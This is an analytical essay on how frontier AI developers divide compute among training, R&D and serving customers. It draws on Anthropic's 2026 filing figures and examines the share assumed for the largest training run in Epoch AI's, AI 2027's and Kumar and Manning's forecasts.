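Growth also affects the split between training and serving, because a developer pays to train a model before serving it. Suppose each model costs as much to train as to serve over its lifetime, and spending on serving doubles from one model to the next. While the developer serves one model, it spends twice as much training the next, so training takes two-thirds of its compute at any given time rather than half. If spending on serving grew fourfold per model, training would take 80%.

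### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the 2026 figures are unaudited. The results list a single "compute and infrastructure" expense. Sacra warns that this expense includes more than the cost of serving customers, so subtracting it from revenue doesn't give a gross margin.

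| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Amodei's example has $1.50 of revenue per dollar of total compute. Anthropic had passed that ratio by the second quarter but made nowhere near the profit in his example. Over the first half of the year, its revenue exceeded its compute and infrastructure costs by $7.3 billion, but $8.0 billion of other costs left it with an operating loss of $693 million.

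The best evidence on the split covers the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the October filing attributes most of the period's $8.9 billion compute bill to R&D, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers. Some estimation is hard to avoid because the same chips can be used for both. Sacra's account of the third quarter gives only a combined total of $9.9 billion.

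If serving took less than a third of the compute bill, it cost under $3.0 billion and brought in $16.3 billion of revenue. Each dollar spent on serving then brought in at least $5.50, compared with $3 in the $100 billion example. R&D would have taken more than two-thirds of the bill if nothing else used a significant part of it.

The higher revenue per dollar of serving compute changes the split between training and serving even if the company values research no more than before. At $5.50 of revenue per dollar, the $150 billion of revenue in Amodei's example would require only $27 billion of serving compute. The developer could spend the remaining $73 billion on training and still make the same $50 billion profit.

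It also indicates roughly how much demand could change Anthropic's own split between R&D and serving. Suppose the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 all paid for compute in that year. If revenue stayed at the annual rate of $80 billion that Sacra estimates for October, serving would take about $15 billion and leave 79% for R&D. If revenue averaged $240 billion, serving would take $44 billion and leave 37%. Some of the commitments may pay for equipment that lasts beyond that year, and Anthropic could buy more compute if sales grew that fast.

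The press figures for 2025 are fairly consistent with the filing. Epoch AI calculated its $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, and revenue in the later filing was $4.585 billion. Adding $4.1 billion for R&D would bring the year's compute to $6.8 billion. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That is plausible given the $3.4 billion for the following quarter. The inference figure may still be too high, because a gross margin can include costs other than compute.

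| Developer and period | R&D share of compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50–60% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (plan) | 69% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | probably over 67% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% |

Each of these developers spent at least half of its compute on R&D. The two with the least revenue, MiniMax and Z.ai, had the highest shares, as we would expect from Amodei's account of demand. His 50% figure looks low for companies growing this fast.

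### The case for more than half

Dwarkesh Patel objected during the interview that Amodei was treating the 50% share for training as a constant. If AI is improving quickly and more compute speeds it up, he argued, a developer should spend more than half on training and accept that it won't make a profit. Amodei replied that the returns to training grow only logarithmically, so after the first $50 billion, an extra $20 billion might do more good in serving customers or hiring better engineers. He also said that 50% wasn't exactly Anthropic's target and would probably vary.

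Patel answered that even diminishing returns could be very valuable if the result is an AI as capable as a human genius. He thinks V in the earlier formula is larger than Amodei's split implies, and that it depends on competitors. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more than $300 billion, Patel said it would if a rival was buying that much.

A second example from the same interview fits Patel's position better than Amodei's. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to serve. The model makes a $2 billion profit over its life, but that same year the company spends $10 billion training its successor. Training takes 91% of the year's compute spending, and the company loses $7 billion. Amodei means the even split to describe a later stage, when the cost of training each new model has levelled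 off. A high training share during rapid growth is therefore consistent with his view, and the two men disagree mainly about how long the growth will last.

Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis and isn't related to the podcaster, goes further. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview also by Dwarkesh Patel, he put the current split at 60% training and 40% inference and predicted that inference's share would shrink. He said a megawatt of compute costs a developer about $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had gone as high as $50 million. With a cost of $10 million and revenue of $50 million, a developer could put the $40 million surplus into training. Training would then take 80% of its compute without investors' money, but only if the developer had no other costs.

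He expects developers to do roughly that, because they would rather build more capable AI than pay dividends. He sees serving customers mainly as a way to pay for more training. This goes against a common expectation that inference will take over most compute as AI spreads. He thinks running models will still take most of the chips, but that much of that work will be rollouts and other internal use rather than answers for customers.

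Dylan Patel said the shift had already begun. Anthropic kept adding more compute each month, but its revenue was growing more slowly than earlier in the year, so more of the new compute must have gone to R&D. The third-quarter results seem to support him at first, since compute spending rose 78% from the previous quarter while revenue rose only 47%.

But higher prices could explain that gap. Under the June terms, Anthropic was paying SpaceX roughly 60% to 95% more than the going rate for a long contract. If the whole $5.0 billion of short-term compute carried that premium, it would have cost $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion at the long-contract rate, and the quarter's bill would have been 34% to 44% higher than the previous quarter's. Revenue grew slightly faster than that, even after price cuts that Nolan reports cost Anthropic about $600 million. The comparison is rough, because the second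 quarter probably included some expensive compute too, and Anthropic may have learned to serve more customers with each chip. But the results don't show a clear move towards R&D.

Such a move wouldn't tell us who is right either, because Amodei's account also predicts that more chips go to research when sales slow and customers aren't using them. A better test is what a developer does when customers want more than it can serve. In 2026, Anthropic could have moved chips from research to customers but instead paid a large premium for extra chips, which suggests that it valued its research compute at least that highly.

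### Investors and self-improving research

Shareholders might resist an increase in the proportion of compute used for training. Dwarkesh Patel imagined a developer with close to 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 that wants to raise that proportion from 60% to 70%. This would move 2 gigawatts from serving customers to training. At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, the developer would give up $200 billion a year. Dylan Patel thought $70 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt was more likely by then, which would put the lost revenue at $140 billion to $160 billion a year.

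Anthropic's shareholders would find it hard to stop this. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. Investors can still refuse to buy new shares. Anthropic planned to raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees from its own share sale, close to what its commitments require it to pay over the following year.

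The argument for giving training a higher share of compute becomes stronger if AI speeds up AI research. A doubling of R&D compute is worth more if each experiment teaches researchers more, or if AI agents can run experiments that staff have no time for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to achieve this speedup and a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it doesn't. According to Rijo, the November amendment added that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

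An agreement to slow AI development could also change the split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the company wants to make public, and says the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated their pace. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

### What this means for the largest run

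A developer can devote a large share of its compute to R&D and still use little of the total for its largest run. Dylan Patel said pre-training Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Anthropic had just under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so the run would have used at most about a tenth of its chips at that time.

At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, two months on 200 megawatts costs $330 million to $500 million. That is 5% to 7% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. It is less than 2% of 2026 spending, assuming the fourth quarter costs at least as much as the third. The two Patels discussed but did not settle whether reinforcement learning took more compute in total than pre-training. If reinforcement learning took the same amount, these shares would double, but they would still be similar to GPT-4.5's 6% to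 10%, or below it.

The disagreement over the training share therefore affects estimates of the largest run less than the uncertainty about how R&D compute is divided. GPT-4.5 took about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. At that rate, a developer with $100 billion of compute would spend $4 billion on its largest run if half the budget went to R&D, and $5.6 billion if 70% did. Denain and Wu's estimates of the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs varied more widely, from about 10% to 23%.

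## Epoch AI's projections for 2030 and the share they assume

Epoch AI has twice forecast how large a training run could be in 2030. Both forecasts depend on how much of the world's computing power one developer can get and how much of that it uses to train a single model.

Epoch AI's first forecast, from 2024, starts from its finding that the compute used for the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year. Six more years of growth at that rate, starting from the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B, would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI then checked whether electricity, chip production, training data or communication delays would prevent such a run. It concluded that the run was probably feasible and that power was the tightest limit. For power and chips, it had to assume what part of the world's supply one run could use. Its middle assumptions were that the largest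 company would have a third of all AI chips and use 80% of them to train new models. It also assumed that a run would last two to nine months.

### Where the 80% comes from

Suppose last year's models took one unit of compute to train, and that serving a model takes as much compute as training it. Serving last year's models then takes one unit this year. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so this year's models take four units to train:

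4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

Epoch AI's explanation of this figure contains a slip. In a footnote, Epoch writes that one-quarter of total compute will run the old models and three-quarters will train new ones, but then concludes that training gets 80%. An appendix repeats this wording. Serving uses a quarter as much compute as training, which is a fifth of the total, so 80% is correct on these assumptions. The three-quarters figure would be correct if training compute tripled each year.

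The equal amounts for training and serving come from the trade-off Erdil described between the two. The 80% share also requires a full year between training a model and serving it. If the gap is shorter, training compute grows less in the meantime and its share is lower.

| Gap between training and serving | Growth in training compute | Training's share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4× | 80% |
| 6 months | 2× | 67% |
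| 3 months | 1.4× | 59% |
| None | 1× | 50% |

Six months is probably more realistic than a year, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or newer. The resulting 67% is also close to Anthropic's apparent R&D share in the first half of 2026, based on its accounts.

A bigger problem is that Epoch AI's forecast uses the 80% as the share of chips that one run occupies, while the derivation gives the share of a year's compute that goes to training all new models. Epoch AI mentions that developers will also need chips for experiments, but it subtracts only the share used for inference.

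It does give a reason for the high figure, which is that a company can put most of its chips into a large run at the start and use them for inference afterwards. xAI may have done this with Grok 4, which could have occupied 80% of xAI's chips at the peak. Other developers have used much smaller shares. GPT-4.5 used about 40% of OpenAI's chips when its run began, GPT-6 Astra probably used about 14%, and pre-training Mythos used at most about 10% of Anthropic's.

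### From the world's chips to one run

Epoch AI based the company's share on Google, which had the most AI chips at the start of 2024. It estimated that Google had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, out of 1.5 to 3.5 million in the world. Google's share was therefore about 33% (range 20% to 50%). If 80% of those chips go to the largest run, that run uses 26% of the world's chips (range 16% to 40%). The introduction has a wider range, 10% to 40%.

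Epoch AI's forecast assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by the supply of fast memory and by the factories that join it to the processors. It also assumed that chips would get 44% faster each year. Its middle estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents could go to a single run in 2030, which implies a world stock of roughly 380 million.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
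|---|---|---|
| World stock | 100 million ÷ 26% | about 380 million H100-equivalents |
| Largest company | 33% of the world stock | 125 million |
| Chips for the run | 80% of the company's chips | 100 million |
| Speed in use | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40% utilisation | 8 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Largest run | 4.2 months at that speed | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The 4.2 months is the geometric mean of two and nine months, and using it reproduces Epoch AI's estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI expected to become standard. On this estimate, chip production would allow a run more than four times as large as the trend required, though the range is wide, from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

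Power was a tighter limit. Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 90 gigawatts in 2030, with other uses needing 60. A training run that got 26% of the remaining 30 gigawatts would have about 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI's range for a run spread across several sites was 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The middle of that compute range is almost exactly on trend.

Both supply forecasts now look too low. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world would reach 380 million in early 2029. The 2024 forecast also put the largest company at about 10 gigawatts in 2030, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

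### If final runs get only 10% of R&D compute

If the 80% covers everything that counts as R&D compute, the forecast gives the largest run a much larger share of that compute than it had at OpenAI in 2024. In the example above, the company has 100 million H100-equivalents for R&D, which provide 100 million chip-years of compute in a year. A 4.2-month run on all of them would use 35 million chip-years, or 35%. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs used about 10% of R&D compute, and the largest used 82% of that, or about 8% of all R&D compute.

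| Assumption | Chip-years | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All R&D chips for 4.2 months | 35 million | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| All final runs, at 10% of the year's R&D compute | 10 million | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Largest run, at 82% of final runs | 8.2 million | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |

The largest run shrinks to slightly less than a quarter of its original size, rather than to a tenth, because the original run already left the R&D chips free for almost eight months of the year. Spread over 4.2 months, the smaller run would occupy 23 million H100-equivalents, or 19% of the company's fleet, slightly more than Astra's share.

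By this calculation, chip production alone still allows a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but only just. The middle value of the power forecast falls to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of that. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it makes up the difference in about a year, so only a very large error in the share would move the date of a given run by much.

The error matters more for a budget. Someone who expects a company with 125 million H100-equivalents in 2030 to use 100 million of them for one model would overestimate the size of that model's training run more than fourfold.

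### The $200 billion cluster

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates several trends to 2030. The largest models that year would use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. Training them would draw about 10 gigawatts and need clusters costing around $200 billion, or nearly 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI's summary of the report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives a lower figure of more than $100 billion for the clusters and puts the training runs at about 10²⁹ FLOP.

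The report also puts the amortised cost of developing a single model at "billions of dollars". Whether this is consistent with the cluster's price depends on how long the run lasts. The table shows how much of the value of a new $200 billion cluster a run would use up, assuming the whole price is for hardware.

| Length of run | Even depreciation over five years | Losing 28% of its value in the first year | Electricity |
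|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $6.7 billion | $10.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 6 months | $20 billion | $30 billion | $3.5 billion |

The third column uses the faster depreciation that Cottier and colleagues assume. The electricity figures assume 10 gigawatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A six-month run would cost $24 billion to $34 billion in total, and a two-month run would cost $8 billion to $12 billion.

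Two months is probably the better assumption for this forecast, because the report notes that leading training runs seemed to have stabilised at about that length. The price of the cluster, the size of the run and the cost of the model are also consistent with each other if the run lasts two months, but not if it lasts six. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that 30 million H100-equivalents would cost about $200 billion in 2030, or $6,700 each. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in two months and 3.8 × 10²⁹ in six.

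The report's growth rates can give a different answer. It finds that the amortised cost of leading models has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the price of the clusters has grown 1.9-fold. At 2.5-fold a year, Grok 4's $490 million would become $48 billion after five years, more than even a six-month run would use up. At 1.9-fold, it would become $12 billion, in line with a two-month run. Longer runs can explain the gap between the rates, because each run used a larger part of its cluster's life than the one before. If runs stop getting longer, their cost should grow no faster than the price of the cluster.

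A cost of $8 billion to $12 billion would also be a plausible part of a developer's budget. If the run took 6% of the year's compute spending, as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI, the developer would be spending about $130 billion to $200 billion a year on compute. For a six-month run to take the same share, the developer would need to spend $390 billion to $560 billion a year.

### Inference at 60% to 80%

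In 2024, Epoch AI expected training to get 80% of compute in 2030. A year later, it collected figures that large developers reported and found that inference had received 60% to 80% of compute, which leaves 20% to 40% for training.

The new figures describe the past, so they don't directly contradict a forecast. But they are hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind it. If a model takes *k* times as much compute to serve as to train, and training compute grows fourfold before the next model, training's share is:

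4 ÷ (4 + *k*)

A share of 40% requires *k* to be 6, and a share of 20% requires 16. But according to the 2025 report, a model's lifetime inference will probably take about as much compute as its training, which would make *k* about 1.

Differences between companies probably account for much of this. Meta had reported that about 20% of its AI compute went to large training clusters, but it served much smaller models at enormous scale, and small models need training too. OpenAI had reportedly spent similar amounts on training and inference. Company accounts released since then show R&D using half or more of compute at OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. For developers like these, 60% to 80% is therefore too high for inference, and 80% is probably somewhat too high for training.

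Epoch AI expects training and inference compute to grow together, because a better model makes each dollar of inference more useful. It expects this with "significant uncertainty" and doesn't appear to have published a newer forecast of training's share. Its September 2026 estimate that OpenAI's compute was split about evenly in 2025 fits this view, but covers only one company in one year.

Customer demand could still push the split towards inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed by Google and other providers has been growing about tenfold a year. If both rates continued for two years, capacity would grow about 12-fold and demand about 100-fold.

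Token counts overstate the growth in demand for inference compute, because many of the extra tokens may come from small models that need little compute. Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and ordinary users to switch to cheaper ones, both of which would limit how many chips developers have to move from research to inference. Inference capacity is also growing faster than raw computing speed because chips and software are improving. Li found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, while capacity for agents, which read long inputs and work through many steps, grew 4.6-fold.

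### How a run can outgrow the world's supply of chips

The largest runs can grow faster than total compute as long as they take a growing share of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while under way. It expected training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year and capacity only 2.3-fold, and considered 2.5% low enough for the share to rise accordingly.

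The available room depends heavily on how fast capacity grows, and later estimates of that growth are higher. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge in sales in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in total capacity will settle near the same rate.

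The table shows what share of the world's chips a run with 1,000 times the compute would need in 2030. It starts from a 2.5% share in 2025 and assumes run length and utilisation stay the same.

| Yearly growth in world capacity | Growth over five years | Share for the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 64× | 39% |
| 2.5× | 98× | 26% |
| 3.3× | 391× | 6% |

At the growth rate in the 2025 report, training one model would occupy 39% of the world's AI chips, far more than the report's figure of 2.5% and more than any single developer has had recently. Longer runs and number formats that let each chip do more operations would lower the share. At the 3.3-fold rate, the run would need little more than twice its 2025 share.

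The largest training runs' share of the world's AI compute doesn't seem to have risen so far. The 2025 report cites an estimate of 3.7 million H100-equivalents available in mid-2024, so GPT-4.5's 63,000 were about 1.7% of the world's capacity. Astra's estimated 250,000 were about 1.6% of the 16 million that may have been running at the start of 2026. Both percentages are uncertain.

### The leading developers' share

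A training run can't use more chips than its developer has. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Five leading developers together probably used less than half. The table combines these estimates with the more detailed ones Epoch AI published in September.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
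|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

The two totals depend on how long it takes to install chips after they are sold. About 16 million would be running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. Smaller language-model companies, users of open models, recommendation systems, and developers of video, biology and robotics models probably use much of the rest.

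These shares are far below the 33% that Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Epoch AI based that figure on all of Google's recent TPUs, not just those available to Google's AI laboratory. With a share of 11% to 15%, the earlier calculation gives a training run of 7 × 10²⁸ to 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, rather than 2 × 10²⁹.

However, the leaders' share may rise a lot by 2030. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. At the same rate, OpenAI would go from 11% to 33% in just under four years, by late 2029. The 2024 assumption could therefore turn out right for 2030, even though it was wrong about the present.

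### When the room runs out

A developer's largest run can outgrow its fleet until it occupies as many chips as the company is willing to give it. The time this takes is:

years = ln(highest share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(run growth ÷ fleet growth)

The table starts from Astra's estimated 14% and assumes that the largest run grows fivefold a year, entirely by using more computing power at once.

| Yearly growth in the fleet | Years until the run takes 40% | Years until it takes 80% |
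|---|---|---|
| 4× | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projected that this kind of reallocation would sustain fivefold growth for only one or two more years. The table shows a similar period if the fleet grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3 each year and the company stops raising the largest run's share at 40%, which is about where GPT-4.5 started. The period is much longer if OpenAI or Anthropic can keep quadrupling its fleet each year.

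Lead times are one reason to doubt that they can. Larger clusters take longer to plan and build, and Epoch AI's projection adds a year of delay for every tenfold increase in a developer's compute. Such delays limit the whole fleet before they limit the largest run, because the company can still move chips to the run from experiments and customers. Once the run has reached its highest share, it can grow only as fast as the fleet, unless it lasts longer or uses the chips more efficiently. If the fleet were growing 2.5-fold a year, a run that had been growing fivefold would slow to that rate.

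The fleet can also outgrow the world's supply for only a limited time. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can't keep quadrupling each year unless the world's does. Epoch AI calculates that this would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, spending has to triple annually. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, or about 9% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

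## AI 2027 and a forecast of model counts: two other ways to set the share

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast gave the largest run 80% of a company's chips, but other forecasters have chosen very different numbers. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how many chips such a company would have and how it would divide them. The same month, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted how many models would pass the compute thresholds that regulators use. They also use a share for the largest run, but it is a share of the whole industry's training compute, not of one developer's budget.

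### How OpenBrain divides its compute

Dean starts from OpenAI's position in 2024 and projects a leading company's compute through 2027. The table shows the first and last quarters of 2027.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
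| AI agents doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| *Pre-training's part of training runs* | 60% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 5% |

"Training runs" covers both pre-training and post-training. OpenBrain trains its last large base model in 2026 and spends 2027 improving it through post-training. Pre-training therefore falls from 24% of OpenBrain's total compute in 2024 to 1% in late 2027.

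The share of compute used for experiments grows the most. By 2027, AI agents do much of OpenBrain's research, so the company has more ideas than chips to test them on. Dean keeps the agents' share at 6% because running more of them would leave too few chips for experiments. Synthetic data stays at 20% or more because post-training needs so much of it. OpenBrain delays the release of its best models in 2027 because they speed up its own research, and the share used to serve customers falls to 13%.

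Training runs can use more chips even as their share of the fleet falls. Dean expects the average fleet to grow from 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 15 million in late 2027. Over that period, the number used for training runs would grow from 100,000 to 3 million, and the number used for experiments from 10,000 to more than 5 million.

Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", unlike the parts on chip production and on who gets the chips. Some public evidence supports the customers' row. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. For synthetic data, Dean had to imagine how OpenAI might have used the chips, with an example in which GPT-4o generates 500 trillion tokens and OpenAI keeps about one in 16 for training.

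The 40% share for training runs in 2024 is hard to support. Dean considers it consistent with a four-month pre-training run on 100,000 H100s, plus two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number. Together these would use 650,000 chip-months, which is only 22% of the 3 million that a fleet of 250,000 chips supplies in a year.

Dean's 40% for full training runs is closer to the share of spending that OpenAI itself called training, which made up 44% of its estimated compute bill but went mostly to things other than final runs. To spend 40% of the bill on full training runs, OpenAI would have needed nearly six more runs the size of GPT-4.5's, without releasing any of the resulting models. Much of the 40% more likely went to experiments, to which Dean assigns only 4%.

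### Recomputing one run

Dean uses these shares to project the training of a series of fictional models. Agent-2 trains from April 2026 to March 2027. During that time the world has an average of 38 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenBrain uses 14%, and training runs take 36% of OpenBrain's compute:

38 million × 14% × 36% ≈ 1.9 million H100-equivalents

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, and a year has 31.5 million seconds. At 30% utilisation, the run comes to:

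1.9 million × 10¹⁵ × 30% × 31.5 million ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Dean's figure is 2 × 10²⁸. Other parts of the forecast assume 40% utilisation, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁸ and also rounds to 2 × 10²⁸. The 36% is roughly the average of the 40% for 2026 and the 30% for early 2027, weighted by fleet size.

The calculation assigns a full year of OpenBrain's training compute to one model, leaving none for final runs of smaller models or for large runs that fail. GPT-4.5 accounted for 6% of OpenAI's compute spending. With the same share of OpenBrain's compute, Agent-2 would use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a sixth as much as in the calculation.

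### What has happened since

OpenAI is the natural company to compare with OpenBrain, since Dean used OpenAI's figures for 2024. The fleet averages below assume smooth growth during each year, and the one for 2026 also assumes that OpenAI's fleet triples.

| | Dean's forecast | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average fleet, 2025 | 1 million | about 900,000 |
| Average fleet, 2026 | 4 million | about 3.2 million |
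| Compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion | about $50 billion (plan) |
| Serving customers, 2025 | 30% | 40–50% |
| Serving customers, 2026 | 28% | about 31% (plan) |

The fleet forecast has held up well. Dean also expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

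The spending forecast is further off because computing has stayed more expensive than Dean assumed. The 2026 forecast works out to 86 cents per H100-equivalent hour, while OpenAI's plan works out to about $1.80. Dean's financial projections, elsewhere in the same document, are closer, with compute costs of $16 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026.

The forecast overestimated the largest run. Dean expected Agent-1 to finish training in February 2026 with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, released seven months later, used an estimated 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP (see above), less than a quarter as much. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest run a possible exception. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, but it stressed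 how uncertain this was.

If OpenAI had roughly as many chips as Dean expected but trained a much smaller model, the error in his forecast must be mainly in the share of compute he assigned to the largest training run. The forecast period for Agent-2 runs until March 2027, but to match it, OpenAI would have needed to use about 60% of its estimated 2026 chips for one model for a year.

The 2027 columns can't be checked yet, and they depend on an event that may come later than assumed. Dean assumes that AI can replace a leading company's human programmers by March 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gives a median estimate of mid-2028 for a similar milestone, when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. He had previously expected it in late 2029. On the mid-2028 estimate,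 the shift from training runs to experiments would come more than a year after Dean's dates.

### The largest model share

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold in rules the Biden administration proposed. They first project the world's AI compute, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case. They then assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide that training compute among models of different sizes.

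The last step requires the "largest model share", which is the compute of the year's largest run divided by the total training compute of all models released that year. The data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train.

| Year | Largest released model | Largest model share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 46% |
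| 2022 | Minerva (Google) | 15% |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 37% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | about 10% |

The 2023 value follows from Kumar and Manning's totals for that year. They also found 78% for 2018 but excluded it as an outlier.

These percentages are shares of an industry total, so they don't measure how one developer divides its budget. Suppose all the models released in a year cost $1 billion to train, and the largest cost $400 million. The year's largest model share is 40%. If that model's developer spent $6.8 billion on compute that year, its annual share is about 6%. If the developer doubled its spending on experiments, its annual share would fall but the largest model share would stay at 40%. Another large model from a competitor would change only the largest model share.

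The share also depends on release dates. GPT-4.5, for example, counts towards 2025 although OpenAI trained it in 2024. If GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP was 10% of the 2024 total, adding GPT-4.5's estimated 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to that total would have raised the largest model's share to nearly 40%.

Because there are so few data points and no clear trend, Kumar and Manning run their forecast many times with shares between 5% and 50%. For 2025 to 2028 they draw low shares more often, with a median of about 16%, because they expect more developers to train models at the largest scale. There is enough compute for only two runs of the largest size at a share of 50%, but enough for 20 at 5%.

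A low share matters because it lets the same compute produce more models. Kumar and Manning illustrate this with 10³⁰ FLOP of training, 90% of which goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest takes 50% of the total, a typical model in that group uses about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and there is enough compute for five or six of them. If the largest takes 5%, a typical model uses a tenth as much, and there is enough for 56.

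The effect on the forecast depends on the threshold. The table compares Kumar and Manning's main results with those from an alternative version that draws the share uniformly from between 5% and 50%, with a median of about 28%.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models by end of 2028, median share 16% | Median share 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 165 | 137 |
| 10²⁶ | 81 | 68 |
| 10²⁷ | 27 | 26 |
| 10²⁸ | 3 | 4 |

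A lower share produces more models above the thresholds now in use but slightly fewer above 10²⁸ FLOP, because the largest models are smaller.

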